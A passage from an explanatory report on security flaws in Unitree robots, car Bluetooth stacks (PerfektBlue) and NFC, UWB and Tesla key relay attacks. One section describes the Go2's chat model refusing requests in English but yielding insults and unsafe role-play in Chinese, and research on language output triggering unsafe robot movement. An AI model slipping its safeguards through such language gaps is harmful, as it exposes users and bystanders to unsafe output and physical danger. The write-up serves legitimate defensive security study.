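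| 9. Weak rules for releasing a robot | A captured request or a compromised app | Cryptographic proof of ownership |
| 10. Open firmware access | A cable to the USB port | Signed firmware and a locked port |

### Set-up secrets, certificates and a default login

The first two flaws, the shared set-up key and the fixed proof of identity, are among the flaws behind UniPwn, the Bluetooth takeover of September 2025. Huang and colleagues add the third, which affects the owner's network. Anyone who records the set-up traffic can use the shared key to decrypt the Wi-Fi password, then join the home or office network and reach other devices there. Shared keys are avoidable even on a robot dog. Sabouri notes that each Spot, made by the American company Boston Dynamics, has its own key.

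The first two of the ten flaws had already been documented, and the third follows directly from them, although the paper describes all ten as "previously undocumented". Makris had posted the key in July 2025, and IEEE Spectrum explained the weak proof of identity in September. The official entry for the shared key, NVD's *CVE-2025-60250* (2025), dates from 25 September. The paper's 30 references don't include this disclosure. The team may still have found the flaws independently, since the app's code was enough to reveal them.

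Huang and colleagues studied the same set-up process as Makris and Finisterre but did not report the command injection that gave UniPwn root access. AHA! lists Go2 firmware up to version 1.1.8 as affected. Huang and colleagues do not say which firmware version they tested, so a reader cannot tell whether they missed the injection or had a robot on which Unitree had already fixed it. They also do not mention any attempt to notify Unitree.

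The fourth flaw is in the encrypted link between the phone app and Unitree's cloud. An app should check that a recognised authority issued the server's certificate and that the certificate belongs to the server it meant to reach. The code that the team prints skips the second check. The team concludes that the app accepts any certificate, but the code does not show this, because skipping the name check does not by itself turn off the issuer check. The error is still serious, because someone who controls the network between phone and cloud could pose as Unitree's server and read or change login tokens and session messages. In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches had reported a related fault in the G1, where a program on the robot connected without verifying certificates.

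The default login is the simplest of the ten weaknesses. The Go2 runs a remote-login service with a factory user name and a trivial password, and never requires the owner to change them. Anyone on the same Wi-Fi, including a guest, can log in and bypass the Bluetooth checks, the cloud account and the language model. Huang and colleagues say that an intruder could alter control programs and disable safety functions, but they do not demonstrate either. They also do not state whether the account has full administrative rights.

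The paper is inconsistent about this fifth flaw. An overview list describes it as a fallback to WEP, a Wi-Fi encryption method that researchers broke in 2001, but the abstract, threat table and detailed text all identify it as the default password. No test or code in the paper supports the WEP claim, so readers should disregard it.

### Who counts as the owner

The Unitree app passes movement commands to the robot through a service that runs on the phone. The service does not check which app is calling it, so any other app on that phone can also send commands. An attacker must first get a malicious app onto the owner's phone, which makes this flaw harder to exploit than the default login. The Go2 also wrongly trusts the phone when it accepts programs from the Android app without checking them. NVD's *CVE-2026-27510 Detail* lists firmware 1.1.7 to 1.1.11 as affected by this second flaw.

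The next two flaws concern *ownership binding*, the record in a maker's cloud that ties a robot to one user's account. After Bluetooth set-up, the app reads the robot's serial number and sends it to Unitree's server with the user's login. If the robot has no owner yet, the server registers the sender as the owner. This approach, known as "trust on first use", can work well when the sender has to prove possession of the device. Here the only proof was the Bluetooth exchange, which anyone with the shared key could complete. A stranger nearby could therefore claim a new robot before the buyer finished setting it up, or claim one that had just been reset.

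Huang and colleagues also warn that an attacker who has been near a robot while it was in use could later bind it from anywhere. This conflicts with their description of the server, which accepts a claim only when no owner is on record. If the robot already has an owner, the attacker would first have to get that record cleared.

The ninth flaw could let an attacker take a robot from its rightful owner. The server accepted a request to release a robot based on the app's login token, without confirmation from the robot. An attacker would need a captured request or control of the app. The team warns that the attacker could then claim the robot immediately, and do so again each time the owner recovered it.

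Errors in cloud records can expose robots far beyond Bluetooth range. Also in December 2025, Qu and colleagues reported that a flaw in Unitree's cloud management let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. The ownership check that Unitree added for the G1 EDU in 2026 is only as reliable as the record it uses. Neither Paganini nor The Hacker News covers the rules for claiming and releasing a Go2. Huang and colleagues propose putting a secret in each robot's hardware so that the server could involve the robot in any change of owner.

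### A refusal in English, an answer in Chinese

The Go2's chat system refused the team's inappropriate requests in English, but equivalent requests in Chinese produced insults, unrestricted role-play and other unsafe dialogue. Huang and colleagues infer that the two languages pass through different filters or reach different models, some of which lack complete safeguards. They support their finding about the language model with only two paragraphs and one illustrated example.

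The example shows that the robot's safeguards failed in Chinese at least once. The paper does not report how many requests the team made, how often the robot refused in each language, or which model answered. A language model can respond differently to the same question each time, so a few exchanges cannot establish a consistent gap between languages. The team also says that changing dialect or phrasing would get past the safeguards, but gives no evidence for either.

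*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) compared how models respond to harmful and harmless requests in many languages. In languages with less training text, models refused harmful requests less often but still answered harmless ones, a pattern the paper calls the "Multilingual Refusal Gap". Inside one model, harmful and harmless requests in these languages were still distinguishable. In another, strengthening an internal signal taken from languages with more training text restored refusals. The models therefore seem to encode that a request is harmful but fail to use that information to refuse it.

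That explanation doesn't fit the Go2 well, because Chinese is among the languages with the most training text. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 22 models on requests that would shift power between people or groups, and found that they refused in Chinese about as often as the average across eight languages. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), ten models received harmful requests and could make a tool call, which is a request for another program to do something. When they made no tool call, 1.4% of their English answers and 1.5% of their Chinese answers were harmful.

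These percentages exclude the cases in which a model called the tool. The study counted 1,540 English replies without a tool call and 996 Chinese ones. If it made the same number of harmful requests in each language, the models called the tool considerably more often in Chinese. For a robot, this difference could matter more than rude answers, because language models commonly use tool calls to run other software.

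Counting refusals can also hide partial failures. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found generally weaker safeguards outside English. In Mandarin and several other languages, models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

The Go2's gap may come from how Unitree set up the product. Unitree states on its page that use of the GPT feature "varies by country or region", so the company may connect the robot to different services in different markets. If so, Unitree could close the gap by sending every language through the same safeguards. If the weakness instead comes from the model's training, the model's supplier would have to improve it. Huang and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

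### From rude speech to unsafe movement

People also give robots spoken orders, so the 2025 paper argues that a Chinese jailbreak could make the Go2 ignore safety confirmations or move dangerously. The team demonstrated this only in dialogue. The same lead author has since studied the link between speech and movement, but without comparing languages. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports 133,400 trials on four commercial robots, including the Go2 and the G1, to find inputs that made a robot act when nobody had asked it to.

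The Go2 could be made to leap forward without the confirmation it normally requests. On the G1, the software that turns the model's output into movements treated code that named a punch as a command, and the robot punched. The language model had correctly interpreted the request as one for text only. These cases show that harmless-sounding language can lead to unsafe movement, even when the model detects nothing to refuse.

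The evidence is weaker for the Go2 than for the other robots. By default, the Go2 moves after almost every input, so unintended actions are hard to distinguish from ordinary behaviour. When the team replayed the inputs that had seemed to work, only 4% to 50% worked again, depending on which model had generated them. For the X2, a humanoid from the Chinese company AgiBot, the range was 78% to 100%.

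The later study also complicates the argument that the main dangers lie outside the model. It sorted 1,388 unintended movements by origin and found that about 94% began in the language model. In 1,240 cases the model added a goal that the user had never expressed, and in 70 it treated a remark as a request. The other 78 arose after the model had interpreted the user correctly. The sample does not represent robots as sold, since nearly half the cases came from tests in which the researchers had given a G1 or Go2 a planning model from Google. The study still shows that improving how models interpret people would prevent many accidents, though it would not stop someone from logging in with a default password.

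Both papers support putting a barrier between the software that handles conversation and the software that controls movement. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, similarly advises against letting a language model control motors directly. It recommends treating the model's output as an untrusted suggestion that separate software must approve before the robot moves.

### The open USB port

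Exploiting the tenth flaw requires a USB cable. The Go2's main board has a Rockchip processor with a service mode that gives a connected computer direct access to the robot's permanent storage. Manufacturers need a mode like this to load software at the factory and revive a robot that no longer starts. Huang and colleagues found that the Go2's service mode required no password or other authorisation.

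The paper's figure shows the team reading the robot's storage, including the start-up software, operating system and user data. A copy of that storage reveals configuration files, the programs that control the robot, and stored credentials, including any that Unitree reuses across its robots.

Huang and colleagues say that the port also accepts modified software, but they do not show a Go2 starting up with altered firmware. A secure-boot check could block an altered system from running even if someone had written it to storage, but the team reports finding no such check. The flaw in Unitree's update files, which NVD's *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* (2026) also records, gives indirect support from another group. It does not involve the USB port, but it too suggests that the robots cannot reliably distinguish Unitree's software from someone else's.

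If the port allows rewriting as the team describes, an attacker could use it to bypass the robot's software protections. The check on Bluetooth messages, the login password and the limits on movement are all programs or settings in the robot's storage. An attacker who can rewrite that storage can replace them without guessing a password or breaking a key. An owner who inspected the robot afterwards would be relying on software that the attacker might also have replaced.

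An attacker who can alter the programs on the robot could interfere with what the language model receives and how the robot uses its replies, even if the model runs in a distant data centre where the attacker cannot alter it. Those programs send the model the user's words and carry out its replies. Altered versions could send different words, ignore a refusal or move the robot without consulting the model.

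Only someone with physical access can do this, such as a technician, a person left alone with the robot, or the previous owner of a second-hand one. The paper does not report how long the work takes or whether it requires opening the casing, so it is unclear whether a few minutes alone with the robot are enough. Rental companies and buyers of used robots have particular reason for concern because they cannot know who has handled a machine before them.

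### Why a perfectly aligned model would not be enough

Huang and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model "cannot compensate for fragile cryptography, weak authentication, or unprotected debug pathways". They did not test an aligned model on a compromised Go2. They reason that commands sent through the phone relay or the control session never reach the model, so it cannot refuse them. Someone with a login or the ability to rewrite firmware can also change the software the model depends on.

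Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*. They write that a robot made of safe parts can still be unsafe, because steps that are each harmless can combine into a dangerous sequence. A correctly understood instruction can also lead to a collision, because language leaves out force, friction and timing. The two papers share several authors, so they should not count as independent support.

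The team's remedies follow the same order of dependence, starting with firmware protection, which they regard as the most important. For this they want secure boot, authorisation for loading new software, restrictions on service ports, and a block on reinstalling older versions with known flaws. They then propose a separate identity for each robot, authenticated commands, and consistent safeguards in every language. Separate keys are not enough if the cloud releases them too freely, as the G1 EDU showed.

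Huang and colleagues also call for firmware that outsiders can audit, which could conflict with locking the port, because the team read the Go2's storage through the open port. Unitree could reconcile the two aims by letting owners read the robot's software while allowing the robot to run only signed versions. It would first have to remove any secrets that the robots share.

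## The PerfektBlue Bluetooth flaws in cars

Carmakers often buy the software that handles Bluetooth from suppliers. One widely used product is OpenSynergy's BlueSDK. The Hungarian security firm PCA Cyber Security found four flaws in BlueSDK and combined them into an attack it named PerfektBlue. The firm used it to run its own code on the head units of the Volkswagen ID.4 and the Skoda Superb, and on one from Mercedes-Benz. A head unit is the computer that runs a car's central screen, navigation, music and hands-free calls.

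A flaw in a licensed component spreads to competing companies, whereas the Bluetooth flaws in Unitree's robots spread because one company reused its own code. OpenSynergy estimated in February 2026 that more than 400 million cars contained BlueSDK, and said that virtually all major carmakers used it. SecurityWeek's *Millions of Cars Exposed to Remote Hacking via PerfektBlue Attack* lists mobile phones and other portable devices as products that also use it. The 400 million figure includes cars with the repaired version, so it does not show how many were vulnerable. PCA Cyber Security spoke of millions, and confirmed the flaws in products from the three named makers and from a fourth that it did not name.

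### How four flaws became one attack

The most serious of the four is a *use-after-free*, in which a program releases the memory that held an object and then mistakenly uses the old address again. If an attacker has meanwhile placed other data there, the program treats that data as the original object. In BlueSDK, the mistake is in the part that lets one device control music playback on another. It allows an attacker to run code with the rights of the Bluetooth program, according to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2024-45434* (2025).

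The other three flaws look minor. In one, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2024-45433* (2025), the program detects a problem with incoming data but processes it anyway. In another, described in MITRE's *CVE-2024-45432* (2025), it passes the wrong variable to a function, which can disclose information. In the third, described in MITRE's *CVE-2024-45431* (2025), it fails to reject an invalid channel number. The German technology site heise remarked in *PerfektBlue* that the researchers had not explained what harm this last flaw could do.

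| Entry | Kind of flaw | Researchers' score | Score in the official records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-45434 | Use of memory already released | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2024-45433 | Processing continues after a failed check | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| CVE-2024-45432 | Wrong variable passed to a function | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| CVE-2024-45431 | Invalid channel number accepted | 3.5 | 5.3 |

Evdokimov, the researcher at the firm who found the flaws, explained at a conference in Japan how they combine (*PerfektBlue*, 2025). The use-after-free let him write to a memory address of his choice, and a chain of the logic errors leaked information from memory. An attacker who can write anywhere but doesn't know where anything is will probably crash the program. With the leaked information, Evdokimov could make the head unit run functions he chose. As in the Unitree attacks, the separate severity scores do not reflect how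 much the flaws depend on one another.

According to CyberInsider, the team had no access to BlueSDK's source code and worked from the compiled programs in the head units. It tested software from 2020 to 2023. The attack gave the team the rights of a Bluetooth application on the ID.4 and those of another limited user account on the Mercedes unit. An attacker would have needed a further flaw to gain root access, so PerfektBlue alone was not a takeover in the sense used here. Even with these limited rights, CyberInsider reports, an intruder might reach location data, the microphone and the contact list, among other things.

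Researchers later took complete control of an ID.4's head unit in a demonstration that the German press reported in November 2026. WinFuture's *Sicherheitslücken im VW ID.4* (2026) lists secret listening, vehicle tracking and manipulated displays among the results. Schmidt (2026), in *VW ID.4*, places the demonstration at the Nullcon conference in Berlin and says the researchers used both Bluetooth and Apple CarPlay, the system that shows an iPhone's apps on the car's screen. The researchers had now demonstrated the eavesdropping that the 2025 reports described as possible.

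### Why the repair took so long

PCA Cyber Security reported the flaws to OpenSynergy on 17 May 2024. OpenSynergy confirmed them on 15 July and finished the patches in September. OpenSynergy says in *PerfektBlue* (2025), a short company statement, that it supplied the patches to its customers that month.

In early June 2025 the researchers confirmed that the flaws also affected several models from the unnamed fourth carmaker. On 23 June that company told them it had received neither a notification nor a patch through its supply chain, nine months after OpenSynergy sent out the patches. Paganini (2025) reports in *PerfektBlue Bluetooth attack allows hacking infotainment systems of Mercedes, Volkswagen, and Skoda* that the researchers therefore decided to publish without naming the company. They published on 7 July 2025, almost fourteen months after their first report.

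OpenSynergy and the fourth carmaker may both be right. OpenSynergy's direct customer can be the firm that builds the head unit, which then has to add the patch to its own software, test it and pass it on. Each customer also adapts the BlueSDK framework, so a patch may need new work for every product. The problem extends beyond BlueSDK. *Bluetooth Security Testing with BlueToolkit*, a large study of cars, notes that makers may not add a fix to their products even when the Bluetooth standard itself includes it.

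A carmaker whose supplier doesn't tell it about the flaws has few other ways to find out. CyberInsider points out that it is hard to tell whether a device is vulnerable without inspecting its firmware. MITRE reserved four numbers for the flaws in the public vulnerability catalogue in August 2024 but did not publish the entries until 12 September 2025, a year after the patches and two months after the researchers went public. Carmakers can't act on flaws they don't know about, even though UN Regulation 155, a rule on vehicle cybersecurity, makes them responsible for managing risks from suppliers.

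The last step is getting the update from the carmaker to the car. According to heise, owners can receive updates over the air if they have a contract for the service, which usually runs for a limited time, and they usually have to accept each update. Others need a workshop appointment or a USB stick. Mercedes told heise that the researchers had contacted it in November 2024, that it had taken all necessary measures, and that an over-the-air update was available.

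Volkswagen took much longer. In July 2025 it said it was addressing the gap with software updates, and an owner who read that statement could easily have thought the car was safe well before it was. Guyot (2026), in *Écoute de l'habitacle et suivi GPS*, reported on 19 November 2026 that the company was rolling out a fix for the affected ID. models, sixteen months after the disclosure and more than two years after OpenSynergy's patch. On 3 December, NodoZone's *Volkswagen corrige fallos de seguridad en el ID.4* (2026) still described the company as beginning the repair. In Germany, AUTO BILD criticised the delay in *VW-Bluetooth-Problem*, asking why closing a known leak had taken so long.

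### How serious the flaws are

PCA Cyber Security called the use-after-free critical but scored it 8.0, which counts only as high, as heise pointed out. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later added a score of 9.8 to MITRE's record. CISA assumed that an attacker could work from anywhere on a network and that the victim needed to do nothing. Both assumptions are hard to reconcile with an attack on these cars, which needs a Bluetooth link and a confirmed pairing. Changing the two inputs to "adjacent" and a required user action gives 8.0, the same as PCA's score.

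Volkswagen considered the practical risk small. In a statement to the outlet that published The Hacker News' *PerfektBlue Bluetooth Vulnerabilities* (2025), it said that an attack works only if four conditions hold at once:

- The attacker is no more than 5 to 7 metres from the car.
- The ignition is on.
- The head unit is in pairing mode because the user is connecting a device.
- The user approves the attacker's device on the screen.

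Volkswagen said the attacker also has to stay within that distance to keep using the car's audio functions. It advised drivers to check that the number on the car's screen matches the one on their phone, and said it knew of no malicious use.

The distance limit protects cars the least of these conditions. WinFuture reports that the 2026 ID.4 demonstration worked at 5 to 10 metres, and heise notes that attackers can extend Bluetooth's range. The need for approval protects cars much better, since a driver typically pairs a phone with a car only once. Hire cars and shared cars will meet the conditions more often because each new driver may connect a phone.

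Whether a user must approve pairing also depends on how the maker has set up BlueSDK. The researchers wrote that their attack needed "at most 1-click from a user", and that some products might allow pairing without any confirmation. They found the flaws on their test devices only after pairing. According to heise, the carmakers do not use the setting that would remove the confirmation step. For the three car brands, the evidence therefore supports an attack on an individual driver who mistakenly approves pairing, but not a silent break-in to every car in a street.

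### From the entertainment system to the brakes

The larger dispute is about what an intruder can do after getting into the head unit. SecurityWeek says an attacker might reach the steering, horn and wipers, but adds that nobody had demonstrated this with PerfektBlue. PCA Cyber Security said that moving further depends on the vehicle's architecture "and might involve additional vulnerabilities". Volkswagen ruled it out, saying that steering, driver assistance, engine and brakes are on a different control unit with its own protection.

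The fear goes back to 2015, when the American researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely broke into the entertainment system of a Jeep Cherokee and interfered with its driving functions. They reached those functions by changing the firmware of a chip that connected the entertainment system to the car's internal network. Fiat Chrysler then announced a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*). After the Jeep case, carmakers could no longer treat a flaw in the radio as a nuisance and had to show that an attacker could not use it to reach the brakes.

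That internal network is usually a Controller Area Network (CAN), over which a car's many small computers exchange short messages. A basic CAN message carries no proof of who sent it, so any device on the same wires can pose as another. Carmakers therefore divide the car into several networks and connect them through a *gateway*, a computer that forwards only permitted messages. For example, a gateway can pass the car's speed to the navigation system but block a braking command from it. An attacker who controls the head unit must also find a flaw in the gateway or a path around it.

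Gateways differ in how well they isolate the entertainment system, and The Hacker News notes that weak isolation can let an attacker move from there to more sensitive parts of the car. PCA Cyber Security demonstrated this in April 2025 on a Nissan Leaf. Its researchers entered through Bluetooth, defeated the secure-boot check, and took over a separate communications processor with a direct connection to the CAN. From there they could operate the mirrors, wipers, door locks and steering. The Leaf attack is a closer parallel to PerfektBlue than the Jeep attack is, because the same firm carried it out and also entered through Bluetooth.

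These two cases explain why heise called Volkswagen's assurance "at least questionable", though it also thought a successful attack unlikely in practice. Neither case shows that the ID.4 has the same weakness. Volkswagen's statement describes a sensible design but includes no test results. WinFuture's list of effects from the 2026 demonstration does not include steering or braking, but a manipulated display could still mislead a driver without any message crossing the gateway.

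A gateway also protects only against attacks that have to pass through it. In July 2026, university researchers used a smartphone to unlock a car and cut its engine from a few metres away, with no warning to the driver. The weakness was in the KARR alarm system, which dealers had fitted to 2.2 million vehicles. Loupia (2026), in *Un fabricant d'alarmes auto expose 2,2 millions de véhicules à un vol*, reports that the American manufacturer had used the same digital key for nearly ten years. DeGeurin (2026), in *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors*, names Honda, Toyota and Jeep among the affected brands. The alarm could already stop the engine, so the researchers did not need to reach the engine through an entertainment system.

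Unitree's robots are more like the car with the alarm than the ID.4, because their Bluetooth radio is on the same computer that runs locomotion. Anyone who gained root access over Bluetooth could therefore control the legs. In 2025 the G1 had none of the protections between an attacker and the ID.4's brakes, which were an on-screen confirmation, a limited user account and a separate control unit.

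Robot makers could move the radio to a separate computer and put a gateway behind it. This would help against a stranger with a phone, but protecting the legs from the computer that runs the foundation model would be harder. A car's entertainment system doesn't need to steer, so a gateway can refuse every steering command it sends. A robot's planning software must be able to make the robot walk across the room or move its arm. A gateway could limit speed or force, but it would have to let ordinary movements through, even if an intruder had ordered them.

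## NFC cards, phone keys and relay attacks

A driver who pairs a phone with a car over Bluetooth usually has to confirm the pairing on the screen, whereas tapping an NFC card counts as confirmation. Researchers have tested how secure these taps are on cars, car chargers and door locks, but hardly at all on robots.

### Little published work on robots

NFC is a type of RFID (radio-frequency identification), in which a reader queries a small chip by radio. Some factories use such chips to control who may operate a machine. The manufacturer ELATEC advertises card readers for robot controllers in *RFID user authentication and access control in industrial automation*. The German company Pilz sells the PITreader, which reads an operator's personal RFID key. According to Pilz (2023), the reader can work with a safety controller to manage access permissions and select a machine's operating mode.

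Two security advisories on this system concern the software around the reader. CERT@VDE, a German organisation that coordinates reports of industrial security flaws, warned in *Pilz* (2024) that a third-party web server in the PITreader could let someone on the network take full control without logging in. In February 2026, it reported flaws in third-party components of the service that authenticates users. Neither description identifies a flaw in the radio link between key and reader.

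Research on other industrial robots has also focused on networks. Operators typically control these robots with a teach pendant, a hand-held panel whose commands, according to TrendAI, reach the robot's controller over the network.

Delivery robots carry goods that only the recipient should take, and *Securing the Future* (2024) notes that some use a one-time password or a phone app for authentication. *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Commercial Indoor Delivery Robot Systems* (Alshammari, Luo and Chen, 2024) surveys 40 models from 14 companies. People call and control these robots through touchscreens, phone apps, pagers and watches. The team tested one robot's Android app but did not test a card reader.

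The TUG, a hospital robot made by Aethon, can carry medicines in locked drawers. In 2022 the security company Cynerio reported five flaws in the TUG system, which Ducklin summarised in *Hospital robot system gets five critical security holes patched*. CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs* says the discovery began when a researcher noticed odd network traffic that seemed to come from lift and door sensors.

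For humanoids, *Not an Accident* (2026) lists known authentication flaws in Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and DDS messaging, but none in NFC. None of these works reports an attack on a robot through a card reader. This may be partly because few robots have card readers, so the lack of reports is poor evidence that the readers are secure.

The work on other machines shows what could go wrong if robot makers adopt card readers. A reader can let in the wrong person, give someone who taps a card more access than the owner intended, or run an attacker's code while processing a card's reply.

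### Lost, copied and relayed cards

A reader can check an NFC card but not the person holding it, so anyone who has a valid card may pass as its owner (*CADRE*, 2026). A common remedy is to ask for a PIN as well. *CADRE* proposes a way for a simple reader to recognise digits pressed on the card itself.

Owners may not notice when someone copies their card, because they still have the original. *Addressing Weak Authentication like RFID, NFC in EVs and EVCs* (2025) describes charging systems whose cards commonly transmit a fixed identifier, which an eavesdropper can record and reuse. Weak encryption can also let attackers forge cards. In 2024 Ian Carroll, Lennert Wouters and other researchers disclosed Unsaflok, a set of flaws in the Saflok locks made by the Swiss company Dormakaba. Schneier on Security's *Security Vulnerability in Saflok’s RFID-Based Keycard Locks* (2024) reports that the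 flaws affected 3 million doors in 131 countries. According to ASIS International's *Security Vulnerability Allows Intruders to Unlock Hotel Rooms Using Forged Keycards*, a single pair of forged cards could open every room in a hotel.

Better cards prevent copying with a *challenge and response*. The reader sends a new random number, and the card computes an answer from that number and a secret stored inside it. Someone who records the answer can't reuse it, because the next number will be different. A correct answer proves that the card holds the secret, but not that the card is near the reader.

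A *relay attack* exploits this gap. The attackers place one device near the reader and another near the card, and these forward messages between card and reader, so the reader receives a genuine answer from a card that is somewhere else. The attackers do not need to break the encryption or even read the messages.

*Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) traces the idea of a relay attack to a puzzle that the mathematician John Conway posed in 1976. A little girl plays two chess grandmasters by post and sends each one's moves to the other. She will win one game or draw both without knowing how to play well. *A Survey on Context-based Co-presence Detection Techniques* (2018) cites radio relays over more than 50 metres against keyless car entry, more than 110 metres using NFC phones, and more than 300 miles in another case.

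### How reply time limits distance

No signal travels faster than light, so a reader can limit how far away a card may be by limiting how long it waits for a reply:

d = c × Δt / 2

Here *d* is the greatest distance at which a card could still answer in time, and *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. Δt is the extra reply time the reader allows, beyond what a card held against it would need. The product is divided by two because the signal travels out and back.

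A tolerance of one microsecond allows a relay to cover up to 150 metres, and ten milliseconds allows 1,500 kilometres. To ensure that a card is within 2 metres, a reader could tolerate only about 13 nanoseconds of delay. Real relays cover less distance than these limits because signals travel through cables more slowly than light, and the equipment needs time to process the messages.

Ordinary NFC readers are far less precise than this. A card may need several milliseconds for its cryptography, and the time varies, so readers allow plenty of extra time. *Opening the Door for NFC Security Research* (2020) explains that NFC's standard waiting limit is a safety measure, not a security feature. When the limit expires, the reader sends its message again, which gives a relay even more time.

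*Distance bounding* is designed to measure reply times precisely enough to detect a relay. Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced it in 1994, according to *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026). In a well-known version by Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn, the card and the reader first use a shared secret to calculate a set of possible answers. The reader then sends a series of quick challenges, which the card can answer almost instantly because the slow calculation is already done. The reader accepts the card only if every answer is correct and on time, so a relay fails because the correct answers it forwards arrive too late.

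The protocol still has to be sound. *Opening the Door for NFC Security Research* mentions a commercial card with a proximity check of this kind and says researchers had already found an attack on it. It also warns that a check in the lower layers of the radio link may measure the distance to the wrong device.

### What ultra-wideband adds

Ultra-wideband (UWB) radio uses very short pulses, so a receiver can measure their arrival time to about a nanosecond. By the formula above, an error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres. A relay adds delay, which makes the key appear farther away. According to EVKX's *Vehicle Access*, the car industry's Digital Key standard uses NFC for a deliberate tap, Bluetooth Low Energy to establish communication, and UWB to measure the distance for hands-free entry.

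UWB ranging can be attacked. An attacker cannot send a signal faster than light, but may try to make the receiver register it too early. *Security Analysis of Time-of-Arrival Estimation via Cross-Correlation under Narrow-Band Conditions* (2026) cites research on the security of UWB, Bluetooth and satellite ranging.

Cars also need to respond safely when the distance measurement fails. *UWBAD* (2024) reports that interference disrupted ranging in every vehicle tested, but does not name the brands. One effect was that the door would not open for its owner. A more dangerous effect was that a car could keep using an old distance reading and wrongly treat the key as still nearby. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes the same problem in a test car, whose doors also opened to a relayed NFC card. It rates the attacks as highly feasible and their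 potential impact as serious.

A car that stays locked when it cannot measure the distance to the key would keep a stranger out, but interference could then lock out the owner. *UWBAD* recommends that carmakers plan for failed and outdated distance measurements. A card or PIN that works without UWB would reduce the inconvenience to the owner, but the card would need its own protection against relay attacks.

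### The Tesla relay attacks of 2022

Two security companies demonstrated relays against Teslas in 2022, one over BLE and the other over NFC. In May, Khan (2022) described the BLE attack for the British company NCC Group in *Technical Advisory*. With Tesla's phone key, a car unlocked without any action by the owner when it judged the phone to be close, based on signal strength and reply time. Khan unlocked and operated a 2020 Model 3 while the paired iPhone was about 25 metres away, at the far end of a house and outside the car's Bluetooth range.

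The relay added as little as 8 milliseconds of delay. Bluetooth devices in this system normally exchanged data at intervals of 30 milliseconds or more, so the delay was hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The attack still worked after Khan added another 80 milliseconds. By the formula, that tolerance allows a relay distance of up to 12,000 kilometres, though he did not attempt a long-distance relay. Encryption on the Bluetooth link did not prevent the attack.

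The weakness extended beyond Tesla. Fernick (2022) warned in a second NCC Group advisory that any product that treated a BLE connection as proof that a device is nearby was at risk, whether or not it encrypted the link. Khan concluded that future vehicles would need to measure the signal's travel time, for example with UWB, to reliably prevent relay attacks.

*NFC Relay Attack on Tesla Model Y* (Pi Rodriguez, September 2022), written for the American security company IOActive, describes an attack on Tesla's key card that also worked against phones that open the car through NFC. One attacker had to be at the car and another very close to the card. If the second attacker used a phone, it had to be within about 4 centimetres of the card, but a special antenna extended this range to more than 10 centimetres. The short range of NFC therefore did not limit how far the card could be from the car.

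Pi Rodriguez called the car's time limit for replies "very permissive". In slides from the following year, *Tesla ModelY NFC relay attack from 1000’s of km away* (2023), he reported that the car accepted replies within roughly 110 to 120 milliseconds. He put a full relay over a 5G phone network at about 98 milliseconds, which is within that limit. He suggested a stricter limit, which he acknowledged could make the key less convenient, and a pause of about ten seconds after a wrong reply.

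Tesla told NCC Group in April 2022 that relay attacks were "a known limitation" of hands-free entry. The Austrian researcher Martin Herfurt (2022) recounts that Tesla gave him the same answer in 2021. Tesla recommended PIN to Drive, an optional four-digit code that the driver enters before setting off. According to Kalinga TV's *Relay attack can unlock & start Tesla Model Y in a jiffy*, Tesla acknowledged that an attacker could still open the car. When enabled, the PIN therefore protected the car from being driven away, but not the belongings inside it.

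### A tap that allowed a new key

Herfurt found a different problem with the key card in 2022. Tesla had made the card more convenient in August 2021 by letting drivers start the car within 130 seconds of unlocking it, without presenting the card again. During that time, the car also accepted new keys. Schneier on Security's *Hacking Tesla's Remote Key Cards* (2022) quotes Herfurt as saying the authorisation was "too general".

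Someone within Bluetooth range could use this period to register their own key, without a login and without any warning on the car's screen. Tesla's own app allowed only owners to add keys, but an attacker could use other software. The mistake was that permission to enter also gave permission to create another key. A distance check on the card would not have helped, because the reader had correctly recognised a genuine card that its owner was holding at the door. PIN to Drive did not help either, according to *Tesla Authorization Timer Attack* on trifinite, the website where Herfurt publishes his research.

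According to EVKX, an attacker who can abuse how a maker issues keys may not need to attack the radio link. The Go2's weak ownership claims over BLE were a similar registration failure.

Tesla closed most of this gap within weeks. By mid-June 2022, Herfurt could no longer register a key during the 130 seconds, although he could still do so at the moment of the tap. By mid-July, tapping the reader on the door pillar no longer authorised a new key. Tapping the reader inside the car still did, so an attacker had fewer opportunities.

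### What Tesla has changed since

Tesla's current manual for the Model 3, *Keys*, describes tighter rules for adding keys. To add a card or fob from the touchscreen, the user has to scan one that the car already recognises. An owner can also add a card through the app. These are Tesla's official procedures, and Herfurt had bypassed the official app, so the car may still accept some unofficial requests. Drivers still have two minutes to start the car after tapping a key card.

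Tesla added UWB to its phone key in February 2024 (Wilson, 2024, *Tesla adds Ultra-wideband support to improve Phone Key functionality*). In the release note, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Ultra-Wideband Phone Key*, Tesla promises "greater accuracy" and more responsive locks and doors but does not mention relays.

The Beijing security company GoGoByte found that ultra-wideband (UWB) hardware alone did not prevent relay attacks. According to VicOne's *From Key Fob to UWB*, GoGoByte found that the Tesla Model 3 supported UWB but did not use it effectively to check distance, because the car still relied mainly on Bluetooth to unlock. Carscoops reports that GoGoByte's relays worked on three car brands, including Tesla.

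Tesla's manual still says the car uses Bluetooth to detect how close the phone is. It mentions UWB only for an alert that warns drivers when they leave their phone in the car. Tesla may have added a distance check without describing it, but these documents do not show that a current Model 3 would reject a relayed phone signal.

The manual does describe one protection for the separate key fob, which stops unlocking the car automatically after lying still for five minutes within range. This prevents a relay attack on a fob left on a hall table. Khan recommended a similar measure for phones, with a one-minute limit.

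### When the card attacks the reader

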